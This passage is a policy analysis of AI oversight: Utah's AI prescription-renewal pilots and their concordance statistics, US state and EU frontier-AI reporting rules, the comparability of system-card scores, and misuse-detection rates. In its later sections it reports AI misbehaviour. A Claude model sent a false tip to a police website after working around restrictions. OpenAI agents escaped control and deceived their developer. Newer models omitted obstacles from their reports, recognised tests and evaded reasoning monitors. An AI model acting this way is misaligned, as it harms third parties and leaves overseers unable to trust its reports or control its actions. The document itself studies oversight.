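This method can only raise the score, because a second physician never reviewed the renewals that the first had approved. If two physicians each objected to 9% of renewals at random, at least one would approve 99% of them, but both would approve only 83%. The 91% figure is a fairer measure of concordance. The 97% figure instead suggests that many of the first physicians' objections were matters of judgement.

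Fierce Healthcare called the sample of reviewed renewals small and reported only percentages, so the precision of the 91% agreement rate is unknown. With 100 reviewed renewals, the true rate could be as high as 95%, but with 1,000 it could be no higher than about 93%.

Doctronic's own physicians reviewed the AI's decisions. They objected to enough renewals to show that they were not approving everything automatically. But Doctronic earns money from renewals, so it benefits if its reviewers approve the AI's recommendations and find its escalations too cautious. The results could come from a good AI that is slightly too careful, from reviewers who lean towards approval, or from both.

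The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the Medical Licensing Board, reports that physicians agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other. It gives neither rate, so outsiders cannot check the comparison. The disputed cases cannot show how often physicians agree with each other, because cases that one physician has already questioned are harder than average. To measure that rate properly, the state would need two physicians to judge the same random sample of cases without seeing the AI's decisions or each other's.

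### What concordance leaves out

The American College of Physicians (2026) argued in a letter to the board that concordance alone does not show that the system is safe. The AI and the physician may agree and both be wrong, particularly if they rely on the same incomplete information.

A May 6 memo from the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) describes how that could happen. It compares the dispensing record that Doctronic checks with a patient's full medical record. The dispensing record may omit laboratory results, blood pressure, a recent hospital stay or a new diagnosis. Suppose a patient has early kidney failure and does not know it. The AI asks sensible questions, the patient answers honestly, and the AI recommends renewing a drug that is no longer safe at that dose. A physician who reviews only the information the AI collected would agree. The case would count as a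 success in the concordance rate, and nobody would give it a risk rating because there was no disagreement to rate.

The office argues that ordinary care often relies on incomplete records too. Physicians work through queues of renewal requests without looking closely at each patient, telehealth companies renew drugs for people they have never seen, and Utah's pharmacists can give emergency refills without a prescriber's approval. This is a reasonable argument, since the AI should not have to meet a standard that most physicians miss. But as the memo concedes, it is weaker for chronic disease, where changes over time matter most. Emergency doctors can also make up for missing records by examining the patient, and a local pharmacist may already know them.

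The office considered requiring access to a full record, or a free telehealth visit, for every renewal. It decided against this partly because an estimated 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider, and they are among the people most important for the pilot to reach. It recommended instead that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or accept a visit, and that it write down the reason when they decline.

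The memo also argued that the risk was modest because the drug list excluded medicines that require routine laboratory monitoring. But the list included four drugs for which the same memo proposed laboratory checks: Doctronic would need current laboratory values on file before renewing three blood thinners, and a blood test before continuing the diuretic chlorthalidone.

The state would have to follow up on patients to find mistakes that physicians and the AI share. It could compare hospital visits between patients whose prescriptions the AI renewed and similar patients who renewed in the usual way. Alternatively, it could give physicians the full medical record for a random sample of renewals and see how often they would have decided differently. The second check would be much quicker because the state wouldn't have to wait for injuries to occur.

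Concordance also measures only the version of the AI that physicians reviewed. After the AI was found to be overly cautious, Adam Oskowitz, Doctronic's other co-founder, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more requests. If tuning removed exactly the escalations that physicians thought unnecessary, the approval rate would rise from 72% to about 81%. But tuning might also cause the AI to approve some requests that it was right to escalate. The agreement does not require the count of reviewed cases to restart after such a change, so the AI could move to lighter review based partly on the record of an earlier, more cautious version.

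Doctronic has a financial reason to escalate fewer requests, although the office says it writes agreements so that a company gains nothing by doing so. Doctronic was charging $4 per renewal in January, according to Becker's Hospital Review. Axios reported that patients whose requests the AI turned down could get a free video visit. Doctronic normally charges $39 for those visits.

### The dispute over the pilot

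On April 20, 2026, eleven of the fourteen members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) signed a letter calling for the pilot's immediate suspension. They objected that the board had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. In its proposal, Doctronic had promised to share its benchmark results with the board and had described the pilot as a chance for the board to learn.

The state refused the next day. In its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), the Utah Department of Commerce pointed out that a licensed physician still reviewed every renewal before it reached a pharmacy, and that several medical professionals had examined the plan before launch. The department invited the board to look at concordance and escalation data as they arrived. It also said the office could cancel the pilot if Doctronic missed its safety benchmarks, although the agreement set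 no values for them.

Physician review was a good reason not to suspend the first phase, but that reason did not apply to the later phases, in which the AI would issue renewals before any physician saw them. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer group, objected to those phases in May, warning that human review would become episodic rather than continuous.

In *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah* (2026), Eric Bressman of the University of Pennsylvania called the state's approach a flawed regulatory playbook. He later told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that Utah should have demanded data on renewals before the launch and was mostly taking the company's word. The evidence before launch supports his criticism, since the main study covered urgent care and both of Doctronic's founders were among its authors. A state spokesperson told Axios that the company's data showed its "prescription recommendations"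 matching those of doctors in more than 99% of cases. If the figure came from the urgent care study, the phrase "prescription recommendations" was misleading.

Utah could have obtained better data without putting any patient at risk. Doctronic could have run its AI on past renewal requests, or alongside physicians who made their own decisions without seeing its recommendations. The first phase is close to such a trial because physicians make the final decision, but the AI's recommendation may influence them.

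Michelle Mello took a more favourable view of the pilot's purpose. The access problem is real, as Mello argues, because many patients cannot easily see or afford a physician, and physicians do not get paid for renewals that patients request by email. Pharmacists generally cannot renew a prescription once it has run out. She also expected the pilot to move quickly past physicians' checks and become one of the first large deployments of an autonomous AI agent in medicine. Mello, who worries about how vendors change their products after approval, is a member of the state's healthcare AI advisory group.

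The argument for accepting some risk depends on those benefits. About three months after launch, the office reported that it had heard anecdotes about convenience and support in several languages but had no robust evidence of benefit. It and Doctronic had agreed to collect core safety metrics first and to leave economic and health outcomes, including effects on particular groups of patients, until later.

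That order is defensible for a small pilot, which would have had too few patients to show an effect on health. But some measures of benefit would have been easy to collect from the start, such as how many patients had run out of medicine before they asked for a renewal. Without a baseline, the state will find it harder to show later that access improved. In its May memo, the office listed adherence, cost and timeliness among the outcomes it was already tracking, which seems to conflict with its earlier account of the postponement.

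The criticism changed the terms. The office set up a joint working group with the board and removed flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeat, and butalbital, a sedative in some headache medicines, from Doctronic's list. The May memo also proposed deleting a clause in Doctronic's terms of service saying the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice", and lifting a cap on damages that could have been as low as $200. Patients who believed those terms might not have complained or sued, and the state would have lost a source of information about harm.

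### Numbers in the later agreements

Utah put pass marks into later agreements. Legion Health's AI renews psychiatric medicines such as antidepressants, and Nolla Health's AI diagnoses mild acne and prescribes creams and gels for it. Legion's terms in the table come from the Utah Department of Commerce, and Nolla's come from the AI office's FAQ.

| | Doctronic | Legion Health | Nolla Health |
|---|---|---|---|
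| Task | Renew about 190 common drugs | Renew psychiatric drugs | Treat mild acne |
| Review before issue | 250 prescriptions per drug group | 250 requests | Every prescription, by two physicians |
| Review after issue | Next 1,000 patients, then 5–10% a month | Next 1,000 requests, then a monthly sample | Weekly, then at least 10% a month |
| Concordance needed | No figure | Over 98%, then over 99% | At least 95% |

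Accounts of Nolla's stages differ. Becker's Hospital Review reported in October that a physician would approve every prescription for the first 100 patients, review decisions after the fact for patients 101 to 500, and then review a weekly sample. The FAQ describes the stages for this kind of pilot in general, so it may not match Nolla's contract exactly.

Legion's first standard allows at most four disagreements in 250 cases. An AI with a true concordance rate of 99% would pass about 89% of the time, and one at 97% would pass about 13% of the time, so the test separates the two fairly well. But if physicians reviewing psychiatric renewals agree with one another only 91% of the time, even an excellent AI would almost certainly fail. That might tempt a company to choose reviewers who rarely object, or to limit the AI to the easiest patients.

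Doctronic's results also show that passing can depend on how concordance is defined. The same five months of data would fail Nolla's 95% standard if only the first physician's view counted (91%), but pass if either physician's approval was enough (97%). Including the escalated cases would lower the rate to 85%. Nolla's prescriptions need approval from two independent physicians, so its agreement has to specify whether concordance requires both physicians to agree with the AI or only one.

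Nolla must also have no missed *hard stops*, conditions such as pregnancy, severe acne or an age under 18 that require the AI to halt or hand the case to a person. Missed hard stops are a more objective metric than concordance, because if the AI prescribes to a patient whose file records a pregnancy, anyone who reads the file can see the mistake, whatever they think about treating acne.

The FAQ requires a record of no missed hard stops over "hundreds of cases", but most patients will never trigger one. If 15 of 300 patients have a hard-stop condition and the AI catches all 15, its true miss rate could still be as high as 18%. The useful denominator is the number of patients who should have triggered a stop. A company can increase that number by running simulated patients through the system, though simulations cannot show how often real patients leave out something important.

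Nolla's terms for serious events are much stronger than Doctronic's. The company must report a severe adverse event, data breach or critical system failure within 24 hours. Once it reports, physicians must immediately return to reviewing every prescription, which protects patients while the state investigates. But because the company loses its autonomy as soon as it reports, it has a reason to classify a borderline event as less than severe. This makes outside review important. Under the FAQ's terms, outside auditors and academic health organisations review de-identified decision logs and test whether the safeguards hold.

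### Outside checks and the end of the first term

The outside evidence on Doctronic comes mainly from a red-team exercise, in which testers tried to make the system misbehave and found potential vulnerabilities. The office concluded that the safeguards greatly limited the risk to typical users and that hard stops prevented the AI from dispensing controlled substances. That conclusion is less reassuring about people who lie to obtain drugs, one of the concerns physicians raised when the pilot began.

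The state has also begun an independent evaluation and a third-party check of the figures that Doctronic reported. In late November 2026, the office's FAQ described auditing as a duty and claimed that the office verifies key figures. It gave no findings from the evaluation or the check, so the published 91% still rests on the judgement of Doctronic's own physicians.

Doctronic's twelve-month term ended in late October 2026. The agreement lets the company request one extension of up to a year, and the statute lets the office grant up to two. A month after the end date, the FAQ still listed the pilot as running from October 2025 to October 2026. It described any continuation as the office's decision but didn't announce one. The pilot was still in its first phase about seven months after its January launch, when Fierce Healthcare reported on it.

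## What frontier AI developers must report today

California, New York and Illinois require developers of the most capable AI models to publish their own safety rules, describe how they applied them, and report certain serious incidents to the state. The European Union has similar requirements in its AI Act and in a code of practice that explains how developers can comply. No American law sets a minimum figure for models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google comparable to the 95% concordance rate Utah set for Nolla Health's acne prescriptions.

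The state laws share most of their wording, and Dunne (2026), in *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation*, says they appear to be intentionally coordinated. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 both take effect on January 1, 2027. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes SB 315 as modelled largely on the other two laws.

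### Who reports, what and when

In all three states, a *frontier developer* is a company that has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A *large* frontier developer also had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year, and most of the duties apply only to these companies. The EU's threshold is 10²⁵ operations, a tenth as high. Only a few models had passed the American threshold by July 2026, according to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems*, but analysts expected about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

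The table draws on the text of SB 53 in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the amending bill published by the New York State Assembly (2026), and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Most of the EU terms come from *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for lab staff from the evaluation group METR.

| | California | New York | Illinois | EU |
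|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published | Safety framework; a report with each new model | Same | Same, with summaries in machine-readable form | Summaries of the framework and model reports, where needed to address serious risks |
| Sent only to the authority | Incident reports; summaries of risks from internal use | Same | Same | Full framework, model reports and incident reports |
| Incident deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
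| If life is in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours | No separate deadline |
| Compulsory outside check | None | None | Annual audit from 2028 | Independent evaluation of most new models |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Same as New York | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

Illinois requires developers to report incidents starting in January 2027, and to publish a framework and hire an auditor starting a year later. The delay makes little difference to what the public sees, because any large developer with a framework in California has already published it.

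The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, and the European Commission was due to start enforcing them in August 2026. Developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before August 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed the code's safety chapter. Meta declined, so it must show the Commission in another way that it meets the Act's requirements.

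The two states also count their deadlines from different events. California gives developers 15 days from when they discover an incident, while New York gives them 72 hours from when they have enough facts to reasonably believe one has occurred. Suppose a developer finds suspicious logs on day 1 and finishes investigating on day 40. Under California's rule, it could argue that it discovered the incident only on day 40 and report on day 55. Under New York's, the report might be due on day 4.

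The American penalties are small. A company with $500 million in revenue takes in about $1.4 million a day, so the maximum penalty for a first violation is less than one day's revenue. If the state catches one false report in four, a $1 million penalty makes hiding a bad result unprofitable only when reporting it would cost the developer less than about $333,000. Delaying a major release could cost far more than that. A developer may commit several violations at once, though, and bad publicity could hurt more than the fine. The EU's penalty is much better matched to the size of these companies, since 3% of revenue is $600 million for a developer with $20 billion in revenue.

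All three states also require smaller frontier developers to report critical safety incidents, but their penalty clauses cover only large ones.

### Developers write the standard they report against

Under SB 53, a large developer must describe in its framework how it approaches ten topics, including the thresholds it uses to identify dangerous capabilities, the precautions it takes when a model crosses one, and its use of outside assessors. The developer must follow the framework. When it releases a new model, it must also summarise its risk assessments and their results.

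The law's opening findings call for "standardized, and objective reporting", but its operative sections do not standardise any safety measure. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards for these disclosures". California therefore requires each developer to have a standard but lets the developer choose it.

Suppose two developers test whether their models could help someone make a biological weapon. One promises extra safeguards for any model that completes 30% of the steps in its test. The other uses an easier test and sets the threshold at 60%. Both release models that stay below their thresholds, and both truthfully report that they followed their frameworks. A regulator can't tell from those reports which model is more dangerous, or whether either threshold is low enough.

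A developer that makes precise promises gives the attorney general more ways to show that it broke one. Promising "appropriate testing" would be legally safer than promising 500 trials by outside experts. New York tries to limit such vagueness by requiring developers to describe "in detail" how they handle each topic, while California requires only a description of their approach. New York's wording should help against the vaguest frameworks, but developers can still choose lenient thresholds.

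Developers can also change their frameworks, but they must publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. This appears to let a developer relax a threshold, release a model under the new version, and publish the change a few weeks later. The report that accompanies the model might reveal the change, since it must summarise assessments made under the framework, but the public could not have objected before the release.

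The case for this approach is that legislators would have chosen the wrong tests. A test written into law in 2025 could well have been too easy for the models of 2026, and a developer could have trained its model to pass it. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), by John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute, calls compulsory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus around published safety frameworks.

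This is a good argument against writing specific tests into statute, but a much weaker one against specifying what companies must disclose about their tests or requiring them to count incidents in a common way. A rule that every developer must report the number of attempts behind each score would still apply after any particular test became outdated.

A few provisions come closer to a common measure:

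- **The computing threshold** is numerical and the same for everyone. SB 53 even tells California's Department of Technology to consider whether outsiders can verify which models are covered when it recommends changes to the definitions. There is no similar instruction for the safety results.
- **Machine-readable summaries** in Illinois are meant to make developers' claims easier to verify. This is a common format without common content, so a computer could collect every developer's scores and still be unable to compare them.
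- **New York's rulemaking power** lets a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services consider additional reporting requirements that would promote safety and transparency. Of the provisions in the state laws, this offers the clearest route to a shared metric.
- **The EU code's evaluation terms** recommend that evaluators get at least 20 business days with a model before its release. That sets a minimum for the effort put into testing, but not for the result.

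None of these provides a baseline for judging a model's reported safety.

New York and Illinois also bar large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. The statement identifies the company's owners, offices and contacts, and the penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day. New York's office decides what else the form must contain, so it might be able to require safety figures. But neither law lets officials reject a complete statement because a model is unsafe, so this is a registration requirement rather than an approval process.

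Under the Illinois audit, the company also chooses the standard. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, explains that auditors confirm that developers comply with their own standards. Auditors can find that a developer skipped a test it had promised to run, but the law does not require them to judge whether the test was any good.

### The false tip to the Philadelphia police

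In July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website on unsolved murders. The site marked it as spam. Anthropic disclosed in October that Claude models had taken unintended actions on several real websites, some run by government agencies (*Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*). In most cases the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal and suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable", according to Fortune.

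It is doubtful that any of these laws required Anthropic to report it. The three states define a *critical safety incident* in nearly identical terms, as any of these events:

- someone gains access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), alters them or steals them, and this results in death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or injury;
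- a frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

The tip ended up in a spam folder, injured nobody, and involved no theft of weights. It fell far short of a *catastrophic risk*, which must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Deception is the closest match, but the law covers deception of the developer, and this tip was sent to the police. If Claude had also misled Anthropic to get around a restriction, the state would still have to show that this materially increased catastrophic risk.

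The reporting rule may not have covered the model in any case. California requires incident reports only for models above the computing threshold, and Haiku is Anthropic's line of smaller models. For other models, the state encourages reports.

The EU's categories are broader and cover serious disruption to critical infrastructure, serious cybersecurity breaches, deaths, and serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. If this false tip had led the police to arrest an innocent person, it might have qualified as serious harm to fundamental rights, which developers must report within 15 days.

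A shorter deadline would not have solved the problem the police complained about. In California, the reporting period starts only when the developer discovers an incident, and in New York and Illinois the developer must at least know facts that point to one. None of the state laws sets a deadline for developers to search their logs or requires them to notify an organisation their model has deceived. A developer's framework must describe how it identifies critical safety incidents, but a commitment about those incidents would not necessarily cover a false tip.

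The same definition matters more for OpenAI, which told California that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Under SB 53, loss of control is a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury. Some of these cases might qualify on other grounds, because the agents deceived OpenAI, and the state could argue that the attack on Hugging Face was a catastrophic risk coming true on a small scale. But a developer could plausibly read the law as requiring no incident report for most of them.

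Without a high threshold, developers might have to report every odd action by every agent, and officials could miss the serious reports among thousands of trivial ones. But a state that requires reports only of deaths, injuries and near-catastrophes will receive very few, and the absence of reports will be weak evidence of safety. The laws also leave out most of the near misses that make aviation's confidential reports useful. A better rule might require immediate reports of severe events, and quarterly counts of agent sessions and of lesser events, such as unauthorised actions on outside systems.

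Incident reports under the American laws may contain little. The laws call for the date, the reasons the event qualifies, and a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and the states' reporting systems must also record whether the event involved internal use. The EU code would give a regulator much more to check. It requires the chain of events, a root cause analysis, and the corrective measures taken or recommended. Companies must also update the European AI Office at least every four weeks until they resolve the incident, and send a final report within 60 days after that.

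California, New York and Illinois exempt incident reports from their public records laws and will instead publish annual reports with anonymised, aggregated information. California's first is due on January 1, 2027, New York's a year later and Illinois's a year after that. The laws don't require these reports to state how much people used the models, so readers may not be able to calculate incident rates from them alone.

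### How good the disclosures are

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, by Wan, Klyman, Kapoor and colleagues, was published in December 2025, just before SB 53 took effect. It scored 13 companies on what they disclosed about their models, with one point for each of 100 indicators satisfied. The average score was 40, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Companies disclosed especially little about their training data and about how people used their models after release.

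The researchers had revised the indicators, so some of the fall may reflect a harder test. The index also measures how much a company discloses, not whether the disclosures are accurate or the product is safe. Still, the range from 14 to 95 shows how much disclosure varied when it was voluntary, and it gives a useful baseline for judging whether the new laws change anything.

Published frameworks let anyone check whether a developer released what it promised to publish, as the Midas Project did in its complaint against OpenAI. It is much harder for outsiders to check whether a published assessment is accurate.

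Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the law provides no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The group campaigns for stronger regulation, but the text of the law supports this objection. SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and protects employees who report violations, but it doesn't give the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports, an express right to inspect a developer's records.

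Singer, Bateman, Chen and colleagues (2026) reviewed SB 53 a year after it passed and judged it more favourably in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report. They call the law a critical first step that generates evidence for later policy. In their account, it lets companies design their own risk management and gives public bodies the power to verify what the companies claim, an approach that *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* proposed in 2025. But they write that California will need to strengthen the system for evaluating models, make sure the government receives enough information on serious incidents, and prepare for AI that automates AI research.

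Those needs are close to what the critics describe. If the state still has to build up its means of evaluation and may not be receiving enough information on incidents, then so far it relies more on trusting developers than on verifying what they report. The Carnegie writers know the subject from different positions (one has since joined the Office of Emergency Services and another Anthropic), which adds to their expertise but also gives some of them a stake in the law's success.

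Other critics think the law covers too few harms. CalMatters (2025) reported objections that the law's definition of catastrophic risk leaves out disinformation, discrimination and environmental damage, and that the law does not apply to government systems that score people for benefits or fraud. Better metrics for catastrophic risk would not address this complaint. Separate laws may be a more sensible way to cover those systems, though, because a discriminatory benefits algorithm needs very different measurements from a model that could help design a weapon.

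### Why scores in model reports are hard to compare

Developers meet the duty to publish results mainly through *system cards*, long documents that accompany new models. The cards contain many numbers, but two developers' figures for "cyberattack capability" may measure very different things.

One difference is the number of attempts. If a model succeeds at a task with probability p on each independent try, its chance of at least one success in k tries is

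1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A model that succeeds 20% of the time has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries, so one developer could report 20% and another 89% for equally capable models. Tools, time limits and instructions can also change the result.

The tested version may differ from the one people use. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), OpenAI reported that, in two tests, its new models were more likely than their predecessor not to mention obstacles that had blocked their work. Extra instructions in Codex, the company's coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions. The same model therefore has at least two scores, and the relevant one depends on whether a customer uses it through Codex. Each developer's framework also determines, under the state laws, when a modified model has changed enough to need a new report, so a published score may describe a version the company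 has since replaced.

Comparisons between one company's models are more informative if the company tests them all the same way. GPT-6.2 Astra scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most of OpenAI's alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as intended.

*Test recognition*, in which a model shows signs of recognising that it is being evaluated, makes even those comparisons less certain, because the model may behave better in a test than in ordinary use. OpenAI's system card reported more such signs in GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (2026).

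Suppose a model misbehaves in a share b of tasks when it thinks the task is real, and never when it recognises a test. If it recognises a share r of the tests, the measured rate is

b × (1 − r)

If b is 2% and r is 20%, the developer measures a rate of 1.6%. If a later model has the same b but recognises 60% of the tests, the reported rate halves to 0.8% even though customers are no safer.

A model that recognises a test may still act as it otherwise would, in which case the measured rate is accurate. Developers can examine this by comparing the model's behaviour in tests where it mentioned being evaluated with its behaviour in tests where it did not. But this comparison relies on what the model writes in its reasoning. The same system card found that GPT-6.2 Astra was better, in some tests, at evading monitors that read this reasoning, so the written reasoning may understate how often a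 model recognises a test.

A reporting rule could require developers to publish the recognition rate next to every behaviour score, along with the exact version, the number of attempts and the tools available. These fields would fit well in the machine-readable summaries in Illinois, although the law doesn't list them. Readers could then see when two scores should not be compared, though the added details would not make different tests equivalent.

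Evidence from actual use avoids part of the problem. If a model submits a tip to a real police website, it has taken that action regardless of how it interpreted the situation. This is another reason to collect counts of lesser incidents as well as test scores.

### What three federal proposals would add

Members of Congress have made three major proposals for frontier AI, but none had become law by early December 2026. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

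The FRONTIER Act builds most directly on the state laws. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced it in July, and Trahan later produced a revised version. As introduced, it required large developers to publish a framework and undergo annual audits. According to *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, a September newsletter by the commentator amuse, developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would also have to hire organisations licensed by the Commerce Department to judge whether their frameworks, if followed, would keep catastrophic risk to an acceptable level.

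Answering that question is much harder than checking whether a company kept its promises, but it addresses the main weakness of the state laws. Verifiers would need some measure of "acceptable", and according to Transformer, the revised bill sets no binding federal safety standards. If each verifier applied its own standard, developers could look for the most lenient verifier.

amuse worries more about capacity. If only a few organisations had licences, new companies could wait months for an appointment, and the shortage would act as a ban. The bill's sponsors anticipated this by requiring an annual review of the market for verifiers. A review would identify a shortage without ending it, but the duty would apply only to very large developers, so small ones would not be in the queue at first.

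The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, where they could see how a developer produced its figures. State officials learn less than this from a published summary. The draft would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. This could have covered the false tip in Philadelphia, although the police would have had trouble showing much damage because the message was marked as spam. The government could also require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Most of the measures would not start for 18 months, which is a long time because developers release new models every few months.

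**Approval before release** is the distinctive part of Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act. Of the three proposals, this one would give a regulator the most leverage to attach reporting conditions like those that robotaxi companies and Doctronic accept. For example, the regulator might approve a model for a year on condition that the developer reports monthly how many unauthorised actions occur per million agent sessions. It might then restrict the model's use if the rate rises above an agreed limit.

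The argument for approval is strongest where harm could be severe and hard to reverse. Representative Josh Gottheimer, who favours mandatory government review of the most advanced models, has argued that third-party audits alone are not enough. An audit a year after release may come too late to prevent an attack, and a fine would not undo the damage.

Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who has since joined OpenAI, argued against a single licensing body in *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch*. He wrote that frontier models pose too wide a range of risks for one body to handle. He also argued that industry and its opponents would both put political pressure on the body, and that it would hold too much power over a fundamental technology. He would prefer private organisations to do much of the work of verifying safety claims.

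The objection about scope is serious, but it applies less to a regulator that reviews a short list of catastrophic risks than to one that tries to cover everything a model might do. The objection about political pressure is harder to answer, and recent events lend it some support. In June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which called for a framework under which developers give the government access to models for up to 30 days before release. The programme is nominally voluntary, but Ball wrote in Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* that it amounted to compulsory licensing, with requirements that nobody knew. Ball predicted that the government would keep refusing general releases until it had a safety standard.

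De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, reports that an export control order then shut down Anthropic's frontier models for 19 days, and that OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 for two weeks. The White House intended to keep its framework secret. The restrictions were shorter than Ball had feared, but outsiders had no published criteria that explained why they began or ended.

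De Mooy accepts that security review before release is reasonable in principle, but wants published thresholds, fixed timelines and outcomes that outsiders can understand. Under export rules, governments have long published the performance levels at which computer hardware needs review, while keeping their assessment methods classified. An AI regulator could likewise announce which capabilities trigger a review and what a developer must report afterwards, without releasing the test questions. If the MONITOR Act gave a regulator power over releases but no such criteria, developers would have a strong reason to please officials but little idea what evidence would satisfy them.

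A federal law could also replace some state reporting without formally overriding it. Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) explains that all three states let developers meet certain duties by complying with a substantially equivalent federal standard. New York would still receive copies of any incident reports developers send to federal authorities. Illinois accepts a federal standard only if it also requires equivalent independent audits. A federal approval system that relied only on government evaluators might therefore leave the Illinois audit requirement in place.

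## Measuring deployment to the public and inside the company

A regulator that receives an incident count from an AI developer also needs to know how people were using the model. Suppose a chatbot's developer reports 200 cases of severe misuse, such as help with a cyberattack, in one quarter and 400 in the next. (These figures are invented.) Six facts about deployment could explain the rise:

| Fact | Possible explanation |
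|---|---|
| Volume of use | The number of conversations also doubled |
| Users and tasks | The developer opened a business product to the public |
| Autonomy | More users let the model work for hours without supervision |
| Model version | A new model replaced the old one |
| Active safeguards | A misuse filter stopped working for some customers |
| Changes since approval | The developer gave the chatbot a web browser |

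The mix of users can matter as much as the total. Suppose severe misuse occurs 0.05 times per million conversations among business customers and 0.5 times per million among free users. If free users' share of conversations rises from 10% to 30% and the rate within each group stays the same, the overall rate nearly doubles, from 0.095 to 0.185 per million.

Conversations are also a poor unit for measuring agents, because a two-minute chat and a ten-hour session in which an agent takes 500 actions each count as one. Hours of unsupervised work or the number of actions would be a better denominator.

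The developer may not have all these facts. When another company builds an application on a model, the developer can count the requests it receives, but that company knows more about who its users are and what they want. A regulator may therefore need reports from both. As a precedent for sharing data this sensitive, Stein and Dunlop point to credit card companies, which continuously send anonymised payment data to the UK's Office for National Statistics.

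### Why a misuse count needs a detection rate

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a developer confirms 120 cases of severe misuse in 2 billion conversations. An audit sample shows that its detector catches 60% of such cases. The estimated total is

confirmed cases / detection rate = 120 / 0.6 = 200

or 0.1 per million conversations. The developer then improves the detector so that it catches 90%. If people misuse the model exactly as often as before, the reported count rises from 120 to 180. A regulator that saw only the counts would think misuse had risen by half. If the detector had instead deteriorated and caught only 45%, the count would have fallen to 90, and the developer would have appeared to be making progress.

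Developers should therefore report the detection rate with the count. A regulator that sets a limit should apply it to the estimated total, because a limit of 150 confirmed cases would penalise this developer for improving its detector.

The detection rate is hard to measure. At 0.1 cases per million, auditors would have to read about 500 million random conversations to find 50 cases. Planting test cases takes less work. If the detector catches 60 of 100 planted conversations, its true detection rate on conversations like those is probably between 50% and 69%, which puts the total number of real cases between about 170 and 240. But testers may write more obvious requests than people who are trying to avoid detection. The detector would then catch a smaller share of real cases than of planted ones, and the estimated total would be too low.

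Auditors can also use cases found in other ways, such as through the police or victims. If the detector had already flagged 30 of 50 such cases, that again suggests a detection rate of 60%. This method has a similar weakness, because the cases that outsiders notice may also be the easiest for the detector to catch.

The count also depends on how many flagged conversations the developer's staff read. If they read a random half, they will confirm about half as many cases as they would by reading them all. A full specification would include the numbers of conversations flagged, reviewed and confirmed, as well as the detection rate.

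### Europe's templates for online platforms

Social media companies in the European Union already report some of these figures in a common format. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to publish reports on how they moderate content, but at first each company chose its own categories and layout. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) introduced templates that platforms have had to use since July 2025. The templates have fields for government orders, notices about illegal content, moderation on the platform's own initiative, complaints, and the use and accuracy of automated moderation. The largest platforms, with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, must also break the accuracy figures down by language and report how many moderators they employ and how many users they have in each country.

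These platforms report every six months, within two months of the end of the period, in a machine-readable file. Companies may correct a report, but they must label the new version and keep every version public for at least five years. An AI regulator could usefully copy that rule, since it stops a company from quietly replacing an embarrassing figure.

The first reports in the new format came out in February 2026. The European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026) says they make it easy to compare how many moderation decisions platforms make in areas such as scams.

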